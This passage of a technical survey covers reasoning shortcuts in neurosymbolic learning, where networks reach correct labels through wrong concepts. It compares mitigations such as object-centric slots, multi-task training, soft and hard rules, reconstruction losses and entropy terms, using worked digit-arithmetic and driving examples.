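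A model can also learn to find the objects during training. Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, built DeepObjectLog, which uses an object-centric encoder to divide an image into a fixed number of "slots", each meant to hold one object. For every slot, shared networks estimate the probability that it contains an object and the probability of each class. A probabilistic logic layer then adds up the probabilities of all combinations of objects and classes that imply the label. Training also requires a decoder to reconstruct the image from the slots, but it uses no bounding boxes or concept labels.

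They tested it on images with up to three digits, labelled only with their sum. They trained on 75% of the digit combinations and used the rest to test performance on new ones. The comparison model used the same kind of logic layer but encoded the image as a whole and had a separate output network for each possible object. Concepts counted as correct only if every slot in the image was right.

| | Sum correct, familiar combinations | Sum correct, new combinations | All concepts correct, familiar combinations | All concepts correct, new combinations |
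|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image model | 90.7% | 35.8% | 55.4% | 23.8% |
| DeepObjectLog | 94.3% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 65.5% |

Separating the objects helps most on new combinations of digits, as we would expect if the whole-image model learned readings that depend on which digits appear together. The decoder may account for part of the difference. Even with separate objects, DeepObjectLog gets the sum right but at least one slot wrong in about a quarter of the images with new combinations. On images with more digits than in training, it gets the sum right in 69.7% of cases with four digits and 44.1% with five.

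A model that also has to find the objects can take new shortcuts. If it overlooks a 0, it still gets the right sum. It could also put a 4 and a 5 in one slot and read them as a single 9 without breaking the rules, which would bring back the entanglement that separate processing was supposed to prevent. Colamonaco and colleagues say the decoder makes the model recognise zeros, but acknowledge that shortcuts remain a problem for models trained this way.

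Their playing-card task shows why success on a new task doesn't prove that a model has learned the correct concepts. The model learned from labels such as "pair" and "straight", then classified hands containing three of a kind, which it had never seen, with 72% accuracy. But three of a kind depends only on which cards are equal, so a model that consistently swapped jacks and queens would do just as well. It would also recognise every straight, since the cards run from ten to ace and any four in a row include both a jack and a queen.

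Two papers from 2026 require a small number of concept labels to make the learned concepts more reliable. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, combine slots with an autoencoder (a network that learns by reconstructing its input) and use the labels to tie parts of the autoencoder's internal representation to named concepts. A separate reasoning stage then learns rules from the predicted concepts. They report that as little as 1% of the labels can be enough to find complex rules on synthetic and real data. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (2026) also works with as little as 1% of the concept labels for individual objects, and adds a structural constraint to stop the representation of each group of concepts from collapsing into too few dimensions. Because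 both methods learn the concepts before the reasoning stage, the network has less opportunity to learn false concepts that happen to produce the right answer.

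## Adding tasks and rules that share the same concepts

Processing each digit separately leaves all 59 shortcuts in the running example. An engineer can rule some of them out by training the same concept extractor on a second task or by adding rules that forbid some combinations of concepts.

### Several tasks, one concept extractor

In multi-task training, several tasks share one concept extractor, and each task has its own rules. For example, a network reads two digit images, then one set of rules adds the readings and another multiplies them. The training loss averages the two label losses, so the readings have to give both the right sum and the right product.

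In their longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to training on a single task whose knowledge is the conjunction of all the rules. If the tasks have the functions β₁, …, β_T, a deterministic concept map is optimal exactly when

βₜ(α(**g**)) = βₜ(**g**) for every task t and every **g** in the support.

An extra task can never add a shortcut. The joint log-likelihood is the sum of the tasks' log-likelihoods, and the intended map maximises every term, so any other map that reaches the same total must also maximise every term. The optimal maps for the combined task are therefore the ones that are optimal for every task separately. It follows, as *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* points out, that two tasks that are unlearnable on their own become learnable together if they have only one solution in common.

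The theorem relies on the same idealisations as the single-task count and also assumes that all tasks have the same support. If one task has labels for only some of the inputs, its condition applies only to those inputs.

### Which tasks help in the running example

The number of optimal maps depends heavily on which task joins the sum:

| Tasks | Readings of 4 and 5 | Readings of 3 and 2 | Optimal maps |
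|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sum, and "is the first digit larger?" | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the pair (4,5), the answer to "is the first digit larger?" is no, which leaves five of the ten pairs of readings that add up to 9: (0,9), (1,8), (2,7), (3,6) and (4,5). For (3,2), the answer is yes, which leaves three pairs that add up to 5: (3,2), (4,1) and (5,0). One of the 14 remaining shortcuts reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

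The product is more restrictive. Only the digits 4 and 5 have the sum 9 and the product 20, but neither operation depends on their order. A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 gets 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 × 4 = 20, so it makes no mistakes on either task. The digits 3 and 2 can be swapped in the same way, which gives four optimal maps. The overview by Marconato and colleagues says that the sum and the product leave only the intended map on these two pairs, but swapping 4 and 5 is a counterexample.

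A symmetry of a rule is a change to the concepts that never alters the label. Exchanging the two digits is a symmetry of addition and multiplication. It is also a symmetry of the maximum and the absolute difference, so adding those tasks would not remove the swaps. A new task can remove them only if exchanging the digits can change its answer, as it can in the comparison. The difference "first digit minus second" would work even better because, together with the sum, it determines both digits of every possible pair, so no shortcut remains even for a network that reads the two images together.

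The new task also has to cover the right inputs. If only the pair (4,5) had comparison labels, a model trained on the sum and the product could still swap 3 and 2. More generally, Takemura and colleagues report that a network can rearrange two groups of concepts independently when no constraint links them, and that a repair needs at least one new condition for every group that allows a rearrangement.

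The same reasoning applies to the ambulance. The ordinary driving rule has 27 optimal maps for a network that sees the whole image. Suppose every training image also has a label for the correct action in an emergency, when the vehicle stops only for pedestrians. Only the combinations "pedestrian" and "pedestrian and red light" then share both labels. The network can map each of them to either one, so 2² = 4 optimal maps remain. All four detect pedestrians correctly, and the three that are shortcuts make mistakes about the red light only when a pedestrian is present. This rules out the dangerous swap, but the emergency label is equivalent to a concept label for "pedestrian".

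Breaking the symmetries can still leave shortcuts. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) studied symmetries that relabel the values of each concept and turn every valid solution into another valid one. Across eleven families of rules, the share of solution pairs that no such symmetry connects ranged from 0% to 99.9999%. An engineer can use symmetries to find a useful task to add, but still needs to search for remaining shortcuts afterward.

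### The addition and multiplication experiment

Marconato and colleagues tested multi-task training on MNIST-AddMul, a dataset that contains only the digit pairs (0,1), (0,2) and (1,3). They trained models on the sums, on the products and on both. Each model used the same network for both images in a pair.

The number of optimal maps predicts the outcome. Addition has two, the intended map and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. For multiplication, the pair (1,3) has the product 3, so the network can read its digits correctly or swap them. It must read 0 as 0, but it can read 2 as any digit because 2 appears only beside a 0. With ten possible readings for the 2, there are 20 optimal maps. Marconato and colleagues count eight because they allow only four digit values. The addition shortcut reads 0 as 1, which gives wrong products, so only the intended map is optimal for both tasks.

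The table gives averages over ten runs:

| Training task | DeepProbLog: label F1 / concept F1 | Semantic Loss: label F1 / concept F1 | Logic Tensor Networks: label F1 / concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Multiplication | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

Training on both tasks produced nearly perfect concepts with all three methods. On multiplication alone, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never classified the 2 correctly, as expected, because the products don't determine that digit. The zero accuracies on addition are less clear evidence of shortcuts, because DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks did not fit the sums well, so their models are not shortcuts in the strict sense.

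Zeros also limit what a model can learn from multiplication on larger datasets. Xu trained models on MNIST arithmetic tasks with ten random seeds per task and looked for cases where a model reached the right label from the wrong digits. All 94 cases, or 9.4 per seed, had a product of 0. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead. Independent misreadings at the models' own error rates would produce 6.2 cases per seed, so many of the 94 are probably ordinary mistakes that leave the product at 0. An engineer who adds multiplication as a task should make sure that every nonzero digit also appears in pairs without a zero.

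### What an extra task costs

Every additional task needs its own labels. Collecting them takes little work if they already exist, for example as records of what drivers did in different situations. If a person has to look at each image to produce them, they may take as much work as concept labels. For instance, someone who works out the product of two handwritten digits has already read both digits and could record those instead.

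There is also no general method for finding a natural task that removes all the shortcuts, which the overview by Marconato and colleagues names as a drawback. The overview lists successful results for multi-task training only on digit arithmetic, with none on Kand-Logic or BDD-OIA. Counting the shortcuts can show whether a proposed task would be sufficient, but it doesn't produce tasks to test.

### Editing the rules

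Adding a constraint to the existing rules needs no new labels. For the driving task, Marconato and colleagues suggest the constraint that a red light and a green light never occur together. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light breaks this rule if it also detects a green light in the same scene. The training data must include scenes with both a pedestrian and a green light, because otherwise the confusion never breaks the rule.

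The constraint also works only if the network detects green lights correctly. If the decision to stop or go does not depend on green lights, the network can satisfy the constraint by never predicting one, and keep confusing pedestrians with red lights. It can no longer do this if the rules require a green light for "go" and it detects green lights without access to the rest of the scene. It then has to detect the light on an empty road, so it will also detect the same light when a pedestrian is present.

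In some tasks, the rules can't be edited. In MNIST-Addition, for example, the knowledge is the definition of addition, and a rule that allowed 4 + 5 = 9 but not 3 + 6 = 9 would no longer describe addition. In other tasks, an expert may be unavailable, or every constraint that excludes the wrong concepts may also exclude the right ones. The overview lists no rule-editing experiments on its benchmark tasks.

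### Soft rules

A rule that is usually true can still help if the model treats it as a preference. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, start from an ontology, which is a set of formal statements about how concepts relate. They keep the statements that are certain as hard rules and turn the others into penalties. A concept vector that breaks a hard rule gets the weight 0, and any other vector gets the weight

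w(**c**) = exp(−s Σⱼ λⱼvⱼ(**c**)).

Here vⱼ(**c**) measures how badly **c** violates soft rule j, from 0 to 1, λⱼ is the importance of that rule, and s sets the strength of all the soft rules together. With s = 0 the soft rules have no effect, and as s grows they approach hard rules. The probability of a label is the weighted share of the concept vectors that imply it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(**c** | x) w(**c**) over all **c** with β(**c**) = y, divided by Σ p(**c** | x) w(**c**) over all **c**.

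Suppose the label is "stop" whenever the light is red, and the network gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "green" a probability of 0.5. Without a soft rule, "stop" has probability 0.9. If a soft rule gives the combination of red and green a weight of e⁻² ≈ 0.14, that probability falls to about 0.84. The network can recover the lost probability by lowering its confidence in "green", so training pushes it to do that.

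This pressure disappears when the network is certain. If it puts all its probability on "red and green", the same weight appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels, so "stop" has probability 1. Because of this cancellation, which Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge, soft rules do not reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts. They can only make training less likely to end in those that violate the rules.

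A hard rule excludes every map that produces a forbidden concept vector, but an error in a hard rule can do much more damage than an error in a soft one. In the two-concept driving task, "no pedestrian and no red light" is the only vector that explains "go". If an engineer forbids it by mistake, the weighted sum for "go" is zero whatever the network predicts, and training gets no useful gradient from images labelled "go". The same mistake in a soft rule lowers the vector's weight but leaves it above zero. Song and Hoehndorf prove that if errors in the soft rules change the total penalty of any vector by at most ε, the log-probability that the rules assign to a vector changes by at most 2sε.

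They compared soft and hard versions of the same rules on four tasks. The column without added rules shows SPL, which uses a probabilistic logic layer for only the task's own rules. Values are concept F1, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No added rules | Hard rules | Soft rules | Full concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Addition | 21.3 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 99.1 |
| MNIST-Half | 27.2 | 29.8 | 40.3 | 70.3 |
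| BDD-OIA, reduced to six concepts | 27.9 | 33.0 | 36.2 | 45.6 |
| Logic task with three bits | 77.6 | 52.0 | 78.0 | 100.0 |

The logic task shows the danger of an unreliable hard rule. The added rule is violated by 20% of the training examples, and under the hard rule the model could fit those examples only by misreading their bits. Label accuracy still stayed above 99.9%, because each label had a permitted explanation. The soft rule avoided the damage from misreading but brought no clear gain over having no added rule.

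The largest gain, on MNIST-Addition, comes from a rule that the left digit is not larger than the right one. Song and Hoehndorf arranged all the digit pairs to satisfy this rule, so it acts like the comparison task in the running example, with the same answer for every input. Without it, concept F1 dropped from 49.8 to 26.0. The hard version of the rules reached only 26.7, which an error in the ordering rule can't explain, since that rule is always true here.

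Much of the improvement also depends on using the rules at test time. When the model chose the most probable digits that agreed with its predicted sum and the soft rules, its concept F1 rose from 49.8 to 91.5. Reusing only the concept extractor in another system would give the lower score. The extractor also transferred poorly from sums up to 8 to larger sums, where its concept F1 was 7.7, compared with 28.1 for a model trained with full concept labels.

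The six concepts in the driving data are red light, green light, pedestrian, rider, vehicle ahead and clear path. Soft rules improved concept F1 by about three points over hard rules, while label accuracy stayed near 77% for every method. Song and Hoehndorf accepted a traffic rule only if fewer than 5% of the real concept labels violated it, so checking the rules required concept labels even though training did not.

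Randomly deleting soft rules on MNIST-Addition gradually made the concepts worse. A wrong rule that favoured a particular shortcut did more harm as its weight increased, and the method cannot detect such a rule.

### Rules and constraints in one matrix

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, change how the rules reach the network during training. Their method represents a logic program with matrices and evaluates it as

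h = min(1, D(1 − min(1, Q(1 − w)))).

The vector w contains the truth values of all statements and their negations, as predicted by the network or given by the label. Each row of Q lists the conditions of one rule, and D connects each rule to its conclusion. The result h gives the degree to which the rules derive each statement. If a rule has two conditions with truth values 0.9 and 0.8, their shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.3, so the rule derives its conclusion to degree 0.7.

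A constraint has no conclusion, so an earlier version of the method needed a separate matrix for constraints. Takemura and Inoue avoid this by giving each constraint an artificial conclusion z that must stay false. "Red and green never occur together" becomes "z follows if red and green are true and z is false". If the network predicts both lights, the formula derives z, and the loss penalises those predictions. Using a single matrix saves storage but does not change which concept maps satisfy the rules, so any effect on shortcuts must come from how training proceeds.

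They first tested whether networks satisfy a rule in the trivial way described above for green lights. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and supplied the rule "if the rotated image is a 9, the original is a 6", which a network can satisfy by never calling a rotated image a 9. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and NeurASP, a system based on Answer Set Programming, avoided calling the rotated image a 9 in at least 93% of cases and recognised none of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the 6s, and DeepStochLog, which uses probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. When 9 was the missing digit, the matrix method recognised 65.6% and DeepStochLog 96.2%.

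The second test used MNIST-Half and added digit pairs, together with their rules, step by step. The values are digit accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Original four pairs | Plus (0,2) | Plus (0,2), (0,3) and (0,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed in the rules | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, general rule for addition | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
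| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Both shortcuts on the original pairs misread every digit except 0 and 1. Those digits make up about 41% of the test images, so the first three scores in the left column are what a shortcut would produce. Adding the pair (0,2) determines the reading of 2 and, through the other sums, of 3 and 4. The intended map is then the only one that fits, so much of the improvement, which reaches 99.5%, comes from the wider support. Training can still miss the right map when no shortcut exists, as the score of 68.3% shows.

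Takemura and Inoue attribute the differences between methods to the direct link between each network output and a logical statement, but the table only weakly supports this explanation. A shortcut cannot explain DeepProbLog's 0.2%, because every map that fits the sums reads 0 and 1 correctly, so its training must have failed in some other way. It is also unclear how much information the rules provide. The example rules for the matrix method name only the intended digits for each sum, such as 2 and 3 for the sum 5, although 1 and 4 would also be valid, which makes these rules close to concept labels. The example rules, taken literally, would already fix all five digits on the original four pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 41.1%.

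## Reconstructing the input from the concepts

A reconstruction loss doesn't need the extra labels that additional tasks require or an expert to write additional rules, because the training target is the input itself. A second network, the decoder, has to reconstruct the input from the predicted concepts, which is difficult if the extractor has mapped two different digits to the same concept.

### The loss

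People write a 4 with different slants and stroke widths, so a decoder that received only "4" could at best draw an average one. The extractor therefore also outputs a style code **z**, a vector of continuous numbers that captures everything in the image that the rules don't use. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that without this code the decoder would have too little information, which would reduce the benefit of the loss.

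For each training image x, the extractor computes one distribution over concept vectors and another over style codes. The training program samples a **c** and a **z** from them and passes both to the decoder, which computes the probability of the original image, p(x | **c**, **z**). The reconstruction loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the samples:

R(x) = −E[log p(x | **c**, **z**)].

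Training minimises the label loss plus the weighted reconstruction loss,

−log p(y | x) + w R(x),

where w is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Both terms depend on the concept probabilities, so the extractor has to find concepts that give the right label and also help to redraw the image. After training, the model can predict labels without the decoder.

### Which maps minimise it

In their longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues prove which deterministic concept maps minimise the reconstruction loss. They are exactly the maps with

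α(**g**) ≠ α(**g**′) for any two different **g** and **g**′ in the support.

The theorem assumes that each image determines its true concepts and that the model keeps concepts and style separate. The loss then splits into a concept part and a style part. The concept part is the average of −log p(**g** | **c**), where p(**g** | **c**) is the probability that the decoder recovers the true concepts **g** from the predicted concepts **c**. It reaches zero only if every predicted vector stands for a single true vector. If two equally common true vectors share a prediction, the best the decoder can do is give each a probability of one half, which results in a concept loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 on every image with either vector.

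A map that is optimal for both losses must also produce the right labels. Suppose the data covers every combination, the network reads the whole input at once, and n concept vectors imply a certain label. Without reconstruction there are nⁿ ways to map those vectors, as in the first count. With it, no two of them may share a prediction, so only n! ways remain, as Marconato and colleagues showed in their shorter 2023 paper. The effect on four tasks is as follows:

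| Task | Optimal maps, label loss only | Optimal maps, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Driving rule with two concepts | 27 | 6 |
| XOR of three bits | 65,536 | 576 |
| MNIST-Addition | about 5 × 10^78 | about 10^49 |
| BDD-OIA | about 10^903 | about 10^729 |

(The BDD-OIA figures treat the concepts for moving forward or stopping, for turning left and for turning right as three separate groups.)

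Reconstruction greatly reduces the number of shortcuts, but every task still has some. The shorter paper includes a small experiment in which DeepProbLog was trained to predict the XOR of three bits and a decoder was trained to recover the bits. The model did both correctly but still learned the wrong concepts.

When the data covers every combination, perfect reconstruction also excludes mixture shortcuts. In the two-concept driving task, three true combinations imply "stop", and three concept vectors are available to represent them. If the network splits its probability for "pedestrian, no red light" between two of these vectors, the other two combinations have to share the third, and the decoder can't tell them apart.

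### The running example

The theorem compares whole concept vectors, which matters when an input contains several objects. In the running example, the predictions for (4,5) must add up to 9 and those for (3,2) to 5, so the two predicted pairs always differ. A decoder that receives the full pair can therefore reconstruct both images under all 60 optimal maps.

The collapsing shortcut predicts (5,4) for the first pair and (1,4) for the second. The predicted 4 stands for a true 5 in one pair and a true 2 in the other. A decoder that receives the whole pair can use the neighbouring value to determine which digit to draw, but a decoder that reconstructs one image at a time receives only the 4, so it cannot determine whether to draw a 5 or a 2.

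| Decoder | Optimal maps |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| One decoder that redraws the pair together | 60 |
| Separate decoders for the left and right images | 48 |
| The same decoder for each image in turn | 36 |

With separate decoders for the left and right digits, the model can still assign the same concept value to a 4 on the left and a 2 on the right, because neither decoder has to reconstruct both. Using one decoder for both positions removes all 24 collapsing shortcuts and leaves the intended map and the 35 one-to-one shortcuts.

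One survivor is the one-to-one shortcut introduced with the running example, which reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It fits both sums, and its four predicted values are all different, so the decoder can learn to draw a 4 when it receives a 3, a 5 when it receives a 6, and so on. Both losses reach their minimum, and all four digits are wrong. (No label-free objective can rule out such a renaming, for reasons that a later section sets out.)

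The shortcuts that survive reconstruction are no more accurate than the ones it removes. Of the 35 that survive, 29 get all four digits wrong and 6 get two right. Of the 24 collapsing shortcuts that it removes, 16 get all four wrong and 8 get two right.

In MNIST-EvenOdd, a shared decoder that reconstructs one image at a time would rule out 34 of the 35 shortcuts. The remaining one shifts every digit by five, swapping 0 with 5 and 4 with 9, for example. In their experiments, however, Marconato and colleagues used a decoder that takes the codes for both digits together, which can work even if the network reads two different digits as the same one. For example, a network could read 0 and 8 both as 4, 2 as 6, 4 as 8 and 6 as 2, and read the odd digits correctly. For the even training pairs (0,6), (2,8), (4,6) and (4,8), it would predict (4,2), (6,4), (8,2) and (8,4). All the sums are correct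 and all the predicted pairs are distinct, so the decoder could reconstruct every image. In the experiments, reconstruction alone left concept F1 near zero.

### When the style code contains the digit

Separating content from style imposes two requirements. In the extractor, the predicted concepts may depend only on the true concepts, and the style code only on the true style. In the decoder, the content of the drawing may depend only on **c**, and its style only on **z**. The loss enforces neither requirement.

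Suppose the extractor has learned the collapsing shortcut, which reads both 2 and 5 as 4. It can still make one number in **z** positive for every 2 and negative for every 5. The decoder can then use the sign of that number to draw the right digit, and the reconstruction loss falls as low as under the intended map. If **z** can encode the whole shape of the digit, the decoder can reconstruct the image without the concepts, and all 60 maps are optimal again.

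A smaller style code **z** has less capacity to carry the digit's identity, but telling a 2 from a 5 takes only one bit, and the code must still be large enough to represent handwriting. An engineer can check whether **z** carries the identity, without concept labels, by fixing **z**, changing the concept value and seeing whether the decoder produces a different digit. If the output stays the same, the digit's identity comes from **z**.

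If the drawings do change, they also help reveal the one-to-one shortcuts. Under the surviving shortcut above, the decoder draws a 4 when given the value 3, and anyone looking at the drawing can see the mismatch. Inspecting ten such drawings amounts to collecting one concept label per value, which is far less work than annotating a dataset. This check works only for concepts that a person can recognise in a drawing.

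### VAEL, a generative model with a logic program

*VAEL* (Misino, Marra and Sansone, 2022) builds reconstruction into the model by combining a probabilistic logic program with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a random code and learns to redraw the image from it. The code has a symbolic part, z_sym, and a style part, z. A small network turns z_sym into probabilities for logical facts, such as "the first digit is a 4". The logic program uses these probabilities to compute the label, as in DeepProbLog, and samples one complete set of facts. The decoder redraws the image from the sampled facts and z.

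Training maximises

E[log p(x | z_sym, z)] + E[log p(y | z_sym)] − KL.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards correct labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of an image's code z is from a standard Gaussian. Keeping it small lets the model generate new images from random codes and limits how much information z can hold about the digit.

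If the KL term dominates, the code may stop depending on the image, a failure called posterior collapse. The label term protects only the information in z_sym needed to predict the labels. The code must still distinguish a sum of 9 from a sum of 5, but it need not distinguish (4,5) from (3,6), since both sum to 9.

Misino and colleagues tested VAEL on 64,400 images of two digits, labelled with their sum, and on 6,720 images from a small game. Each game image shows a character before and after one step on a 3 × 3 grid, labelled with the direction of the step. They compared VAEL with CCVAE, an autoencoder that ties part of its code directly to the label. VAEL predicted the sums more accurately and generated clearer digits. On the game images, CCVAE reproduced the background but left out the character, while VAEL reproduced both.

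These results provide little evidence about shortcuts, because none of the measures compares predicted concepts with true ones. For generation, a separate classifier read the digits in each new image and checked whether they added up to the sum that VAEL had generated with it. A model that represents the pair (4,5) as (5,4) but draws the digits in the correct order would pass. The game constrains the concepts even less, because six pairs of positions correspond to each direction. A network that reads both positions together therefore has (6⁶)⁴ ≈ 5 × 10^18 optimal maps, of which (6!)⁴ ≈ 3 × 10^11 remain even with perfect reconstruction.

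Misino and colleagues also replaced addition with subtraction, multiplication and powers without retraining the network. Subtraction is a better test of the concepts, because a model that had exchanged the two digits would produce an image with a difference of −1 when asked for a difference of 1.

### Choosing the weight, and a negative result

Any positive weight w leaves the same set of optimal maps, because the intended map minimises both losses. But the weight can matter during training, when the network reduces both losses gradually and reconstructing hundreds of pixels can compete with predicting one label. In the 2023 experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction lowered label accuracy for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks.

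Marconato and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 10 in those experiments. They selected models first by label F1 and then by lowest reconstruction loss, both on validation data. This procedure needs no concept labels, but it cannot detect when a model's style code contains the digit, because such a model does well on both criteria.

In their 2025 paper, Bortolotti and colleagues tested reconstruction on MNIST-SumParity, where the label says only whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. Most of their models also had to learn the rules. The table includes SENN, an existing design with a built-in reconstruction loss, whose final layer multiplies each concept by a score from another network:

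| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Concept collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, given the rules | 99 | 43 | 0.36 |
| SENN, with reconstruction | 99 | 49 | 0.01 |
| Concept bottleneck model, learned rules | 90 | 9 | 0.66 |
| DeepProbLog variant, learned rules | 99 | 7 | 0.80 |

SENN uses almost all ten digit values, so its collapse is low, but its concept F1 is only 49 because it assigns those values inconsistently. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low collapse to SENN's flexible final layer. They doubt that reconstruction is responsible, because adding it to the last two models in the table improved neither the concepts nor the learned rules.

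That failure is worse than the theorem would suggest. The matching step before scoring undoes one-to-one renamings, so concept F1 would have been close to 100 if reconstruction had prevented merging. The loss therefore did not prevent merging, which is the one thing it should guarantee. Its weight in this experiment was only 0.01, which may have been too low, or the style code may have encoded the digits. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

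Reconstructing each object separately looks more promising, judging by the concept scores of DeepObjectLog, the slot-based model described earlier. But the theorem does not explain the model's success, because the decoder works from the slots, which can record a digit's shape even if the predicted class is wrong.

### Why driving scenes are harder

A pedestrian may fill half a per cent of a dashcam frame, so a decoder that redraws everything else correctly but omits the pedestrian gets at least 99.5% of the pixels right. The loss therefore only slightly penalises missing the concept that matters most for safety. CCVAE made this kind of error in a far simpler scene when it left out the game character. A driving scene also needs a large style code for the details that the 21 concepts don't describe, and a code of that size could easily record whether there is a pedestrian.

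Reconstruction also requires training a decoder. For pairs of MNIST digits, Marconato and colleagues used a small one with three upsampling layers. A full driving frame would need a much larger decoder and more computation at every training step.

According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background, for example with bounding boxes or segmentation masks. The loss could then give more weight to the pixels inside each mask. But the masks are also annotations, or come from a detector that makes mistakes, so reconstruction loses much of its advantage of needing only the input. The longer 2023 paper tests other mitigations on BDD-OIA but not reconstruction, and the overview lists no evaluation of reconstruction on BDD-OIA or Kand-Logic.

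## Entropy terms, smoothing and random abduction

Three methods can keep a network from settling on a few concept values with less overhead than a decoder. An engineer can add a loss term that rewards varied predictions, limit the network's confidence, or train it on randomly chosen concepts that fit the label. None of these methods requires concept labels.

### Rewarding variety across a batch

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) uses an entropy term in a task with three digit images, where the third digit is the sum of the first two. The network receives no other information about the digits. Without the extra term it quickly learned to read every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. The remedy adds the following term to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ:

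1 − Hₙ((1/N) Σ Pᵢ).

Pᵢ is the network's probability distribution for the i-th of the N images in a batch, and n is the number of possible values. Hₙ is the entropy with logarithms to base n, so it lies between 0 and 1. The term equals 1 if the network confidently predicts the same value for the whole batch, and 0 if the average prediction is uniform.

The term measures the entropy of the average prediction, so it can't distinguish confident predictions that vary across images from uncertain ones. Suppose a network is certain that one image is a 4 and another is a 5. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is split evenly between the two digits. If the network instead gives both images a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 5, the average is the same, and so is the term. Only the label loss can discourage this uncertainty.

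In the running example, a batch with one image of each digit gives these values:

| Map | Readings of 4, 5, 3, 2 | Average prediction | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 4, 5, 3, 2 | ¼ on each of four digits | 0.40 |
| Collapsing shortcut | 5, 4, 1, 4 | ½ on 4, ¼ on 5, ¼ on 1 | 0.55 |
| One-to-one shortcut | 3, 6, 1, 4 | ¼ on each of four digits | 0.40 |

With a shared reader, the term is higher for all 24 collapsing shortcuts than for the intended map, but it is the same for the 35 one-to-one shortcuts as for the intended map. A decoder shared between the two positions singles out the same 24 maps but requires far more resources.

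The three-image task suits the term unusually well. If the data covers every sum up to 9, a network shared across the three images has only two optimal maps. It must read 0 as 0, 2 as twice its reading of 1, and so on up to 9, so it can read 1 only as 0 or as 1. Reading 1 as 0 turns every digit into 0, while reading it as 1 gives the intended map. Even so, the result depended on the term's weight, λ. The network collapsed with λ = 2, sometimes found the right digits with λ = 4, and always found them with λ = 8. The DeepProbLog paper recommends using the term only to start training, after which an engineer can drop it.

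Two other tasks in the paper show errors that the term doesn't prevent. In one, two networks receive a picture of two coins, and the label indicates whether the coins show the same side. The networks can exchange heads and tails, or exchange coins, without changing any label. If heads and tails are equally common, the average prediction doesn't change either. Of 100 runs with the term, 11 found the expected solution, 33 found an equivalent one and 56 found neither. In a poker task, 4 of 10 runs failed because the network swapped queens with aces or read both queens and kings as kings, a merger that the term is supposed to discourage.

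### When the true concepts are uneven

The entropy term is lowest when the average predicted distribution is uniform, but real concepts are rarely distributed uniformly. Marconato and colleagues, who apply the term to each concept separately in their longer 2023 paper, warn that this mismatch can make it conflict with the data.

Suppose that in the two-concept driving task 10% of frames contain only a pedestrian, 50% contain only a red light and 40% contain neither. A network with the right concepts predicts a pedestrian in 10% of frames (entropy 0.47) and a red light in 50% (entropy 1), so the term averages 0.27. A second network also predicts a pedestrian at every red light but otherwise makes the same predictions. It predicts pedestrians in 60% of frames (entropy 0.97), so its term averages only 0.01. Both networks make the correct decision on every frame, so their label losses are equal.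 Any positive weight on the entropy term therefore gives the second network a lower total loss, even though its pedestrian predictions are wrong at red lights.

The running example has the same problem as the driving task, because six of the ten digits never occur. A network that reads both images together can spread its readings of different (4,5) image pairs over all ten digit pairs that add up to 9, and its readings of image pairs that add up to 5 over all six digit pairs with that sum. This lowers the term from 0.40 to 0.04 while every label stays correct.

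According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, entropy maximisation has not been formally shown to reduce the number of shortcuts, and it fails to prevent them on BDD-OIA. A proof would need an assumption about how often each concept value occurs, because otherwise the intended map may not minimise the combined loss.

### Shortcut risk and knowledge complexity

The case for smoothing rests on a different measure. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, define the shortcut risk as the concept loss minus the label loss used in training. For one input x with true concepts **g** and label y, this difference is

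ln [Σ p(**c** | x) / p(**g** | x)], summed over all **c** with β(**c**) = y.

The risk is high when the network gives the correct label a high probability but the true concepts a low one.

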